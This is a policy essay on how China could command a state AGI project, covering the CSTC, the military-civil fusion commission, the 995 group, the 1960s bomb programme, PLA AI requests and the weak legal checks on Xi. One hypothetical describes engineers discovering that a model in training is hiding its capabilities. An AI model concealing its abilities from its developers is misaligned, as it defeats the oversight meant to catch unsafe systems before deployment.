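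Some decisions did follow the old procedure. In October 1966 the army fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. A meeting under Zhou had approved the test on 11 March, months before the Cultural Revolution began, so the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* rejects one study's claim that Red Guard politics drove the test.

Once both bombs had worked, Zhou let the Second Ministry approve its own projects and turned the commission to missiles and satellites. The commission continued after his death, and its members were still discussing priorities for nuclear weapons with a leading scientist in 1978 and 1979 (NDU Press, 2015).

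China's atomic bomb programme is an imperfect guide to AGI because the state employed almost everyone who worked on it. Jiang, a former party official at a uranium plant, boasts that no Chinese factory hesitated as DuPont had when the American government asked it to build a plutonium plant, and that people ordered to move reported for duty the same day. His account is patriotic, but the situation today does differ, because a new commission would have to take its researchers from private companies that pay them very well.

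### The bodies that exist now

*China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) places three bodies at the top of Chinese science. The Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC) handles mainly civilian research, the military-civil fusion commission handles technology with both civilian and military uses, and the 995 Leading Small Group, a body of the Central Military Commission (CMC), handles defence technology. The CMC also has its own science and technology commission, which is easy to confuse with the CSTC.

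The party created the CSTC in March 2023. South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* links the decision to American attempts to hold back Chinese technology. The CSTC replaced four government groups, and the premier had chaired the oldest. It chooses national research tasks and major projects, deploys the national laboratories, and coordinates civilian research with military research. At first it met about every three months without announcing its meetings. Cheung adds that it has approved several major national projects, but only one, on deep-earth minerals, was public when he wrote. An AGI project could be among the others, although nothing shows that it is.

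Ding's leadership of the commission became public in June 2024. He trained as a materials scientist, worked for about twenty years at a research institute in Shanghai, and later spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, Zheng took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. Cheung points out that the commission still reports to Xi, directly or through the Politburo Standing Committee and the CMC, so Xi keeps the final decision. The two readings are largely compatible, because Xi can leave the daily work to a man he trusts and still overrule him.

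The science ministry serves as the CSTC's permanent secretariat, and Cheung thinks the minister, Yin Hejun, almost certainly runs its general office. Before the reform, the ministry had 364 established posts, and more than 1,000 people including its attached bodies. No other party commission has an office of comparable size. But many scientists resent the ministry because officials with limited scientific expertise control their research money. Its experience is in planning and funding, which are quite different from running a laboratory that trains frontier models.

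Apart from Ding, the only CSTC member Cheung could confirm was the minister of natural resources. That ministry is not central to science policy, so the membership is probably broad. A broad membership would help the commission spread a policy through the government but would also make secrets harder to keep.

The fusion commission is more senior, because Xi chairs it. According to Asia Society, its deputy heads are the premier, the first secretary of the party's Secretariat and the executive vice-premier. The executive vice-premier also heads the commission's general office, where an official of ministerial rank manages daily business. Ding is the executive vice-premier, so he is probably involved in both commissions' paperwork.

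The 995 group is named after May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China's leaders responded with a secret programme to develop weapons meant to keep American forces at a distance, including anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. Cheung writes that the top leadership oversaw the programme directly, but he does not name the group's head or say how many staff it has. The group is part of the CMC, so it comes under Xi, the CMC's chairman.

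The programme's record also shows that a leader can supervise such work for years without knowing which tests are imminent. The anti-satellite test of 2007 and the J-20's flight in 2011 apparently surprised Hu Jintao.

The army reforms of 2016 created the CMC's own science commission, which reports to Xi through the CMC. The science commission manages defence research and looks for military uses of emerging technology. Commentators often compare it with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but Kim, in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, warns against equating the two because primary sources still give little information on the commission's budget, staff and projects.

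The civilian side of this structure barely changed during 2026. In January, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still called Ding the CSTC director. In July he told the country's top scientists to use the "new system to mobilize resources nationwide", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). In October he discussed the development and governance of AI with foreign business leaders, including Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

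On the military side, the CMC now consists of only Xi and one general. Cheung had also noted the rise of officials with careers in defence technology, who held four of the Politburo's 24 seats after the 2022 congress. The party has since expelled two of the four, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui.

### The best argument for each arrangement

If Xi wanted a state AGI effort now, without changing his government, he would probably assign it to the CSTC. The commission already has the authority to choose major projects, and the technology is in civilian hands. China's chip effort may already work this way. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) relays a Reuters investigation into a secret project that built a prototype of the machine needed to make advanced chips. Former engineers of the Dutch company ASML worked on it under false names. The Blaze, an American outlet that tends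 to use dramatic language, places the CSTC at the top of the wider chip effort, with Huawei coordinating institutes and thousands of engineers. A company could coordinate an AGI project in the same way, under a civilian commission that settles disputes.

Ding, a vice-premier, has shown an interest in that work. Trivium China, a consultancy, noted that state television had broadcast his tour of Huawei's normally secretive chip research laboratory. But the visit does not show who gives the laboratory its orders.

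A joint civilian and military commission would suit a technology with both commercial and military uses. Xi chairs the military-civil fusion commission, and both civilian leaders and generals have had seats on it. If the army and a cloud company wanted the same chips, they could argue their cases before Xi, the only person able to settle the dispute. But the commission has mostly coordinated other people's work, which is different from running one laboratory to a deadline, and most companies stayed out of the scheme it oversaw.

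The argument for military command is that an army can enforce secrecy and discipline. It can move people to a remote site, keep them there and punish anyone who talks. The Chinese military has also met an urgent political demand for weapons before, in the 995 programme. If Chinese leaders came to see AGI mainly as a weapon, they could reasonably want the people who build their other weapons to build it. However, Xi has just removed many of the officers he would need, and the leading AI researchers are civilians who might do poor work under a general. In 1960 the air force's commander took over the administration of the missile programme and Qian kept to the science. An AGI laboratory would probably need to separate administration from science in a similar way.

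A new special commission under Xi has the strongest precedent and a Chinese advocate. Jiang proposes re-establishing the Central Special Commission to direct nuclear and other advanced defence work, because he thinks the present system coordinates badly at the top and shares too few resources. He doesn't mention AGI, and his own industry would benefit. Such a body could order a ministry to give up electricity, a company to give up chips and the army to guard the site. The CSTC would have trouble giving orders to the army, as would the 995 group with civilian ministries. The drawback of a special commission is that it would take up the leaders' time. Zhou paid close attention to the bomb project, even to its code names, and Xi would need somebody of similar standing to do the same.

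The way Xi now organises large projects falls short of this. Under what the party calls the "new whole-of-nation system", officials assemble teams from many organisations and use market money as well as state funds. Cheung counts about two dozen central-level consortia, including one for computing networks. State-owned companies lead them, and universities and private firms are members. A similar consortium for AGI would put a state-owned company in charge of people who know far more about AGI than its managers do.

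The party set up the Central Special Commission almost eight years after its decision on atomic energy. An AGI effort might follow a similar course, with the CSTC running it until the laboratory could not get what it needed from ministries and companies. The effort seems least likely to start under military command, though a war could change that, just as disorder led Zhou to put the missile ministry under military control.

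### Three decisions under four chains of command

Suppose the state has gathered 80,000 chips at one site and staffed a laboratory with researchers from several companies. The laboratory must decide whether to start a training run that will occupy all the chips for four months. Later, the PLA asks for the finished model. During the next run, engineers find that the new model is concealing what it can do, and they want to stop the run.

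The entire table is inferred from the known remits of today's bodies and the practice of the 1960s, applied to a hypothetical case. No Chinese document assigns any of these decisions. "Can object" means that a person could raise an objection before the decision, not that they could veto it.

| Decision | Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Civilian party commission | The laboratory, through the science ministry | Ding's commission, or Xi if ministries disagree | Companies that lose chips; ministries and provinces that supply power |
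| Start a large training run | Joint commission | The laboratory or an army institute, through the general office | Xi, as the commission's chairman | The premier, Ding and the CMC's representative |
| Start a large training run | Military command | The 995 group or the CMC's science commission | Xi, as CMC chairman | The CMC's vice-chairman; civilian ministries if the army needs their chips or power |
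| Start a large training run | Special commission under Xi | The commission's own office | Xi, after the members meet | Any member |
| Give the PLA the model | Civilian party commission | A CMC department | Xi, because Ding does not command the army and the CMC does not command Ding | Ding, the science ministry and the laboratory's managers |
| Give the PLA the model | Joint commission | The CMC's representative | Xi | The civilian members |
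| Give the PLA the model | Military command | The service or theatre that wants a copy | A CMC department, or Xi for the most sensitive uses | Rival services and the laboratory's commissar |
| Give the PLA the model | Special commission under Xi | The military members | Xi | The civilian members |
| Halt a run as unsafe | Civilian party commission | The engineers, through the laboratory's director | The director for a few days; Ding or Xi for longer | Ministries that have promised results |
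| Halt a run as unsafe | Joint commission | The director, through the general office | The director for a few days; Xi for longer | Generals who are waiting for the model |
| Halt a run as unsafe | Military command | The chief engineer, to the commander | The commander in an emergency; otherwise the CMC and finally Xi | The commissar and the laboratory's party committee |
| Halt a run as unsafe | Special commission under Xi | The head of the site, by direct line to the commission | Xi, on the advice of whoever runs the commission for him | Any member who fears losing time |

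Under the CSTC, the training run could get stuck before Xi heard of it. A province that didn't want to lose electricity might ask for more studies, and a company might cite technical reasons for keeping its chips. A special commission could overrule them both at one meeting. A general could order his own engineers to start, but the army would still have to get tens of thousands of chips that it doesn't own.

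Whether the PLA gets the model depends mostly on who has it first. If a civilian body runs the laboratory, the army has to ask for the model, and civilians can set conditions. They might provide a version that plans supply movements but withhold one that writes software for attacking computer networks. If the military runs the laboratory, the PLA already has the model, and civilian leaders other than Xi might learn what it can do only when the CMC chooses to tell them.

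A halt is the hardest of the three decisions to get right, because the reason for it is technical and the delay is obvious. The leaders in 1964 could understand a weather report, but few of their successors could judge an engineer's evidence that a model is hiding its abilities, and acting on it would mean losing four months. How the warning reaches them therefore matters. A direct line like Zhang Aiping's would get it to the top quickly and give fewer people the chance to soften it. The science ministry would be slower, but might send it to outside experts first.

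Under military command, the warning would pass through officers who have watched Xi remove most of their superiors. A commander could decide that reporting a delay was more dangerous to him than letting the run continue. But if he couldn't reach headquarters, he could also be the quickest to stop it, since army rules tell officers to use their own judgement when conditions change and they are out of contact.

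### Where all four end with Xi

Xi leads the party, chairs the CMC and chairs the fusion commission. The CSTC reports to him, and he would either chair a special commission or appoint its chairman. None of the four arrangements gives anyone the legal power to overrule him. The choice among them would mostly change which questions reach Xi, who presents those questions and how many people know the answers.

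On this view, the official who prepares Xi's papers has more influence than his title suggests. That official would probably be Ding if the CSTC or the fusion commission ran the effort. Ding would also be an obvious choice to run a special commission for Xi, so he is a plausible manager of the effort in three of the four cases. If the military ran it, the role would go to a general or to the head of the CMC's General Office. The party has expelled Zhong Shaojun, a former head of that office.

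Zhou's position in the 1960s was stronger than Ding's is now. He was premier, had been a revolutionary leader for four decades and had his own standing with the generals. Even so, he left the date of the test to Mao and could not save several members of his own commission. Ding owes his rise largely to Xi. He could tell Xi that a training run was going badly, but he would have less political standing of his own to protect him if Xi didn't want to hear it.

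The arrangements would matter more if Xi fell ill during a training run. The CSTC would still have a director with a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee, and his colleagues there could give him instructions. A special commission would have a deputy if Xi had appointed one. An army laboratory could turn only to the CMC's one remaining general.

### Appointments and documents that would settle the matter

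The clearest evidence would be a party decision like that of December 1962, naming a commission, its members and its powers. The party would probably keep such a decision secret, but signs of it could still appear in documents from lower-level bodies. Cheung learned from a report by Beijing's city science committee how often the CSTC had met, and the natural resources ministry disclosed that its minister was a member. A provincial office's mention of carrying out the "spirit" of a meeting on general AI would be a useful lead, especially if the office also named the meeting's chair.

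Appointments would help show who was in command. If the director of a national AGI laboratory reported to Yin Hejun's ministry and kept a civilian rank, the CSTC would be the likely commander. A serving general as director, or a commissar alongside the director, would suggest that the army was in command. If Ding joined a CMC vice-chairman and the heads of the power and chip industries in one small body with its own office, China would again have something close to Zhou's commission. The 2027 party congress will be an early chance to look for such signs, because Xi must then decide who takes the science portfolio for the next five years.

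Funding can also indicate who is in charge. A budget line in the science ministry would suggest that the CSTC was in charge, while payments from the CMC's equipment department would point to the army. Military handling of freight is weaker evidence. In 1961 the Central Committee classed all the Second Ministry's goods as military freight, although a civilian ministry ran the work, so soldiers guarding a shipment of chips would prove little about who commanded the laboratory that received them. Much better evidence would be an order telling the laboratory's director whose permission he needs to start or stop a run.

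## Whether AI strengthens or weakens the party's hold on the army

Xi would still depend on officers to carry out his orders and tell him the truth, whoever ran a Chinese AGI effort. AI could reduce that dependence. Software can monitor every officer's messages and payments, which no inspector has time to do. It can send an order straight to a drone, so fewer people have to cooperate. It can also draft plans and check reports, work that now takes many willing and competent officers.

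But AI could also weaken the party's hold on the army. Commissars have no way of judging a model's loyalty, as they do with a lieutenant. A party committee can't meet in the few seconds that an automated air defence system needs to respond. The people who run such a system will also understand it better than their superiors do.

AI's effect on the party's hold over the army depends largely on whether that hold means Xi's personal command or the commissars and committees beneath him. AI seems likely to help Xi more than it helps them.

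### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The PLA's requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for work, give the most detailed public picture of what it wants from AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset by hand, consulting the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

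Many of the requests were for decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers information and suggests options to a commander. The PLA wanted some of these to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, and at least one to help senior commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Others were tactical, including one that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If it worked, one small team at a headquarters could direct a force that would otherwise need dozens of crews, any of which might hesitate.

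Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The army calls these weaknesses the "five incapables". According to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the term describes officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. These weaknesses are in skill rather than loyalty, but software that compensates for them would also let Xi dismiss strong officers with less harm to the army's performance.

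Several requests were for tools to monitor people. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts, gambling and use of software that gets around China's internet controls. Another was for recovering deleted data from phones and searching WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling. A third proposed a risk score for "personnel", based on how many dangerous websites they had registered with and how bad those sites were. An army has ordinary security reasons to care about such behaviour, because an officer with gambling debts is easy to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or somebody else, though the word "personnel" suggests the PLA's own people.

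A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, but not that any company built it, that it worked, or that a unit now uses it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many were probably experiments that the PLA thought might well fail. The study does not include classified requests, which probably cover the most sensitive command systems. It also does not count requests by purpose, so readers cannot tell whether the PLA cares more about watching its officers or about finding submarines. The original documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, which makes its quotations hard to check.

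### A monitor that officers run

In the agency model, AI monitoring would raise the chance of detection, and with it the penalty that a dishonest officer expects.

In the invented example of the lying colonel, the inspector visited half of all projects and caught 30 percent of liars, so the expected penalty was 15. Software that examined every project and was just as good at recognising lies would catch 60 percent. That would double the expected penalty to 30, and the party could deter lies that were much more tempting without punishing anyone more harshly.

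The software would probably be better at detecting bribery than false reports about weapons. Bribes for promotion, one of the findings against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, involve payments and meetings that leave records. If everyone on a project falsely claims that a new guidance system works, there may be no record that exposes the lie.

The harder problem is that somebody has to run the monitor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another colonel took a bribe years ago, and a major who runs the monitoring system could erase the evidence. If the colonel has a 10 percent chance of being caught and the penalty is 50, his expected penalty is 5, so he would pay the major up to 5 to erase it. The major faces the same penalty of 50 for erasing it and a 20 percent chance that his superiors notice. His expected penalty is 10, which is more than the colonel would pay, so he refuses.

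Suppose the party now installs better monitoring software, which raises the colonel's chance of detection to 60 percent. He would then pay up to 30. The major's risk has not changed, so any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both better off, and a major who was honest before now has a reason to become corrupt.

The party could fix this by watching the major as well. If the penalties are equal, its chance of catching him has to be at least as high as its chance of catching the officers he monitors, which is 60 percent here. If it can't manage that, it has to raise his penalty from 50 to 150 or more. A second monitoring team could check the first, but the two teams might profit more by cooperating.

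False alarms would give the operators power even if they never erased anything. Suppose the software screens 100,000 officers, of whom 1,000 are corrupt, and flags 60 percent of the corrupt ones and 4 percent of the honest ones. It produces 600 correct alerts and 3,960 false ones, so only about 13 percent of the flagged officers are corrupt. No inspectorate can investigate 4,560 cases properly, so whoever decides which cases to pursue can ruin a rival or spare a friend while appearing to do ordinary triage.

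The alerts in a real system would probably go to the inspectors under Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC. The data would probably travel over networks run by the Information Support Force, which the PLA set up in April 2024. Xi could put the system under the CMC's General Office instead, but that would give the advantage to the office's director. If he hired a civilian company, its engineers would know best what the system misses. Any of these choices would let Xi monitor his ordinary officers much more closely, but would also make him depend more on a small group that he has few independent ways to check.

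### Machines outside the commissar system

The party controls an officer through his beliefs, his career and his fear of punishment, but none of these works on a model. A commissar can ask a model political questions and read the answers, but a model that gives the approved answer about Taiwan may still misidentify targets or contain an enemy's backdoor. The commissar needs engineers to check for these faults, so he can vouch for the model only if he trusts the engineers.

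PLA writers have published little on this question. Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. They found none that dealt specifically with making AI "politically reliable", even though civilian agencies issued rules in the same period penalising AI output that defames the PLA. The RAND team suggests that PLA writers may assume any military AI will already be politically sound. That is plausible, but the review focused on weapons and logistics, so it could have missed articles by specialists in political work.

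The same paper found little discussion of AI escaping human control or causing political instability, but PLA researchers write a good deal about backdoors, invented answers and enemy deception. They also worry about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects. The same could happen to a party committee. If software drafts the three plans it considers, members can vote freely among them without learning of other options.

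In an emergency, a PLA commander may act without consulting the party committee and explain himself later. If most fighting happened faster than people can talk, that exception would cover nearly all of it. The PLA is under pressure to move faster. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a 2026 PLA Daily commentary called for quicker adoption of AI after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran.

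Party committees can meet beforehand to set limits on what an AI system does. A hypothetical air-defence brigade's committee could decide in peacetime which areas the system protects, what it may fire at and when it must wait for a person to decide. The software would then apply those limits exactly, whatever the officer on duty thought. In that respect, the committee would have more control than it has now.

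However, few of the committee's members would understand the settings they were voting on, and they would usually approve whatever the technical officer had drafted. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, writes that AI models can't take responsibility, so the army must make clear who does. If the settings allowed the system to fire on any unidentified aircraft within 20 kilometres, and it shot down an airliner with a broken transponder, the commander and the commissar would share the blame under the PLA's rules, even though neither of them really made the choice.

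### The commander in the laboratory

The PLA has let software take supreme command, but only in war games. In May 2024 a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing described a "virtual commander" in the Chinese journal *Common Control & Simulation*. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, the team works at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It modelled the software on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking and flaws. The software commanded all branches of the PLA in large computer simulations and learned as it played. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* gives one motive for the project, that the army doesn't have enough commanders to take part in all its simulated wars.

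Chen says the software is confined to the laboratory because of the rule that the party commands the gun. Only the CMC may mobilise the PLA, so software can't hold that authority outside the laboratory. Drones and robot dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while command at headquarters stays with people. This division makes sense for the party because a machine that could move armies would be exercising the chairman's authority, while a drone that fires at the wrong target is an accident.

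The experiment is weak evidence that the PLA wants machines to replace its generals. Armies have long used simulated opponents for training, and someone trying to build a better general would have no reason to copy a human general's flaws. But software that has commanded thousands of simulated wars could one day give Xi a second opinion on his generals' plans without breaking the rule.

Rong and Hu, whose essay on AGI and war appeared in PLA Daily in January 2025, belong to the same college. They doubt that AGI would prevent wars by making miscalculation rarer, because it would create a new kind of uncertainty and might make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. They add that it could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first became the best defence. They also argue that if people keep the authority to fire, AGI loses much of its value as a deterrent, but if people give it up,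 machines with no stake in human life will decide who dies. Rong and Hu favour human control, partly because people may misuse AI in moments of passion. They don't mention the party or say which humans should be in control.

An essay like this is its authors' opinion, and no officer has to act on it. PLA Daily's editors check articles for political alignment, so its publication shows that the army would tolerate the argument. The line that people must decide is closer to an official position, because the newspaper repeats it often. The Week (2025) describes an article from New Year's Eve 2024 that called AI a tool for human judgement, not a substitute for it. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found high hopes for AI in decision-making alongside warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy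 manipulation. China also told a United Nations weapons conference in 2021 that weapon systems must be under human control. None of these texts is a regulation on what a commander may delegate to a machine.

Jaehwan Lim, who argued that Xi has made control of the army personal, has measured how often PLA Daily says that human commanders should have the final say over AI. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on a search of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number giving the commander the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The rise is less striking because the number of articles about AI and command roughly tripled over the same period. The writers mostly defend the commander's role on operational grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They seldom add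 that the commander represents the party.

Lim thinks Xi is betting on AI to make up for generals he distrusts, against the army's stated position. But the army's newspaper belongs to the CMC, which Xi chairs, so he has presumably accepted what it prints about human command. He may see no conflict, because a rule that a human commander is always responsible lets him rely on software and still blame a general when it fails.

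Lim's argument about data is stronger. Decision-support systems rely on readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to falsify all three. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to data quality, and a growing number on fabricated data. He found none that connected the pressure to lie with the data the army's AI would depend on. He can't tell whether the writers missed the connection or could not print it.

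The same problem would affect a system for monitoring officers. If it were trained on old personnel files to identify reliable officers, it would learn partly from the judgements of political officers whom Xi has since purged for selling promotions.

Lim accepts that systems which rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to false reporting. This suggests a partial remedy that he doesn't discuss. Software could compare a brigade's reported training with its fuel and ammunition use and with satellite pictures of the training range. Faking all of these is much harder than faking a report, so AI could expose some of the false reports that would otherwise corrupt its data. The party would still need to prevent units from controlling the sensors that monitor them.

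### Promises to keep humans in charge

China has also discussed human control with the United States. After Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said that both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*). Nover writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that this was the first time the two countries had agreed on this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and he called the statement a good place to start (The Edge Singapore).

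Progress after that was slow until 2026. In May, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to open government talks on AI, the first of Trump's presidency (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Before that meeting, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the two sides might discuss the nuclear understanding in more detail.

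In September Xi visited Washington and urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also planned a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

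Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets. The second would allow thousands of them once a person had ordered the attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

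The two leaders also signed a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, stating that nuclear war must never be fought. The three promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The party gives up little by making these promises, because its own rule already reserves command of the army for the CMC. The promises could still help, for instance by discouraging either side from automating its response to a missile warning. But they leave open how many people must be involved in a decision, and which ones. Xi could send an attack order straight to unmanned forces, bypassing every general and commissar, and still keep his word to both American presidents, because a human would have made the decision.

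## What checks would remain on those in command

If Xi can send orders to machines without going through his generals, any restraint on him must come from elsewhere. A check is anything that can delay, refuse, expose or reverse a decision by those in command. Secrecy weakens most checks, so it is useful to test them against a secret project. Suppose Xi has put an AGI laboratory under a small commission that answers to him. The laboratory operates under the name of an ordinary company, and only a few dozen people outside it know its purpose.

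### The party's own bodies

Formally, the party's Central Committee chooses the members of the CMC, including its chairman, and can replace them. It last replaced a chairman against his wishes in June 1981, when Hua Guofeng resigned and Deng Xiaoping took over the post. By then Deng had spent several years removing Hua's allies, and the Politburo had decided on the change the previous winter. The Central Committee was confirming the victory of a stronger rival whom the generals respected. Xi has no publicly known rival of that kind.

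The case of May 1989 is even less encouraging. Deng, who chaired the Central Military Commission but was not a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, wanted martial law in Beijing. Most of the Standing Committee thought it was a terrible idea, according to Torigian (2026) in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, refused to enforce it, but he accepted that Deng's decision was legitimate and said it was better to have a decision than none.

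Torigian attributes this to how Leninist parties work, with power flowing down from a core leader. For Zhao's generation, rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting the party that gave their lives meaning. Xi lacks Deng's prestige as a revolutionary, which might make him easier for his colleagues to resist, but he holds an office that Deng never did. As general secretary he convenes the Politburo, and his colleagues would have trouble even meeting without him.

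Discipline inspectors would be an even weaker check. An inspector posted to the laboratory might catch its director stealing money or inventing results, but the inspectors answer to Xi.

Secrecy would also keep most of the party's leaders from using their powers, because a Politburo member can't object to a training run he doesn't know about. Ding Xuexiang would probably know, and the premier might too because the laboratory would need a great deal of electricity, but the Central Committee's other members would not.

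Succession could check Xi's power without anyone having to defy him. His successor could close the laboratory, publish its work or hand it to somebody else, and Chinese leaders have reversed major policies of their predecessors before, as Deng did with most of Mao's economic policy. But no date is set for Xi to leave, because the constitution limits the premier to two consecutive terms and sets no limit for the CMC's chairman. The Indian analyst Jayadeva Ranade thought the legislature's session of March 2026 appeared to prepare for Xi to stay on in 2027. A successor would also have his own reasons to keep the AGI he inherited.

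### What the congress can ask of the chairman

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, is the only body outside the party with legal authority over the CMC's chairman. In the congress's English text of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), Article 93 establishes the chairman responsibility system. Article 94, a single sentence, makes the chairman responsible to the congress and to its Standing Committee, the smaller body that acts for it between annual sessions.

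Article 92 of the constitution makes the State Council responsible to the National People's Congress and requires it to report on its work. Article 94 makes the chairman of the state Central Military Commission (CMC) responsible to the congress too, but doesn't require a report. Paltiel noticed this gap in 1995 and called the state CMC a "legal fiction", meaning that it was the party's own commission under a second name. Some drafters of the 1982 constitution had wanted to leave the state commission out because they considered the party's leadership of the army already settled.

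Still, the congress has considerable powers on paper. It elects the chairman and can remove him. Under the Organic Law of the National People's Congress (2021), three delegations or a tenth of the nearly 3,000 deputies can propose his removal. A fifth of the deputies can call an extra session. The Standing Committee can oversee the CMC's work, and the congress can appoint a committee of investigation, which every state organ must give the data it requests. If these powers worked as written, a group of worried deputies could obtain the secret laboratory's papers.

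The same laws omit the army at the points where it would matter most:

- Deputies can send written inquiries to the State Council, the supreme court, the chief prosecutors and the supervision commission. The CMC is not on the list.
- Between sessions, the Standing Committee can dismiss members of the CMC only when the CMC's chairman recommends it, under another part of the National People's Congress's Organic Law.
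- The Standing Committee can revoke the State Council's regulations if they conflict with the law. The constitution gives it no matching power over the CMC's.
- The state's auditors cover government departments and state companies. The army's auditors work for the CMC.

The CMC's leaders attend the Standing Committee's meetings without a vote, under rules of procedure published by the National People's Congress (2022). They can also submit bills to the committee. The committee supervises them but can't send them a written question.

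The congress has repeatedly used its power over the CMC to remove members since 2025, but it has never removed a chairman. Its Standing Committee removed Miao Hua in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2025), and He Weidong in October. It removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in August 2026, when the party had not yet formally taken away their seats on its own version of the commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Even then, the legislature was not acting independently, because the law let it act only on Xi's recommendation.

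The National People's Congress is supposed to hold the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) to account, but it has given some of its power to the commission. In December 2016 the congress's Standing Committee suspended parts of the laws on officers' ranks, appointments and benefits during a reform of the officer system, and left the CMC to write the measures that would apply instead. In March 2026 Zhang Shengmin, the CMC's vice-chairman, attended the army deputies' group discussion at the congress and, according to Xinhua's *NPC deputies from military, armed police review govt work report* (2026), urged them to carry out the chairman responsibility system.

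Nobody may arrest or try a deputy without the consent of the congress or its Standing Committee, so a general with a seat could in theory speak up more safely than one without. But the armed forces elect their own deputies and can recall them. The journalist Phoebe Zhang reported in *China removes 6 generals* (2026) that six senior officers lost their seats in June 2026, including Xu Xueqiang of the CMC's Equipment Development Department.

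The National People's Congress would not be able to see a secret laboratory's spending. Its deputies approve defence spending as one large total, and the laboratory's costs could be hidden in that total or in a state company's accounts.

The congress's unused legal powers could still become important, though, if the leaders were divided and one side needed a lawful reason to disobey the other. In 1989 many people in the party hoped that an emergency session would find a peaceful way out, and Torigian thinks the greatest danger to the party that spring was losing control of the congress.

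### Civilian AI rules and the army

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail than most countries. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots and similar services to keep to "core socialist values", and require some of these companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, at the same session where it dismissed He Weidong (CGTN, *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session*, 2025). In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

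None of this would apply to the secret laboratory. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model built for the army would not have to pass the assessment. Article 54 of the Data Security Law leaves the rules for protecting military data to the CMC, which the chairman himself heads, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. The CMC may have strict rules for AI, but outsiders can't read them or tell whether anybody enforces them.

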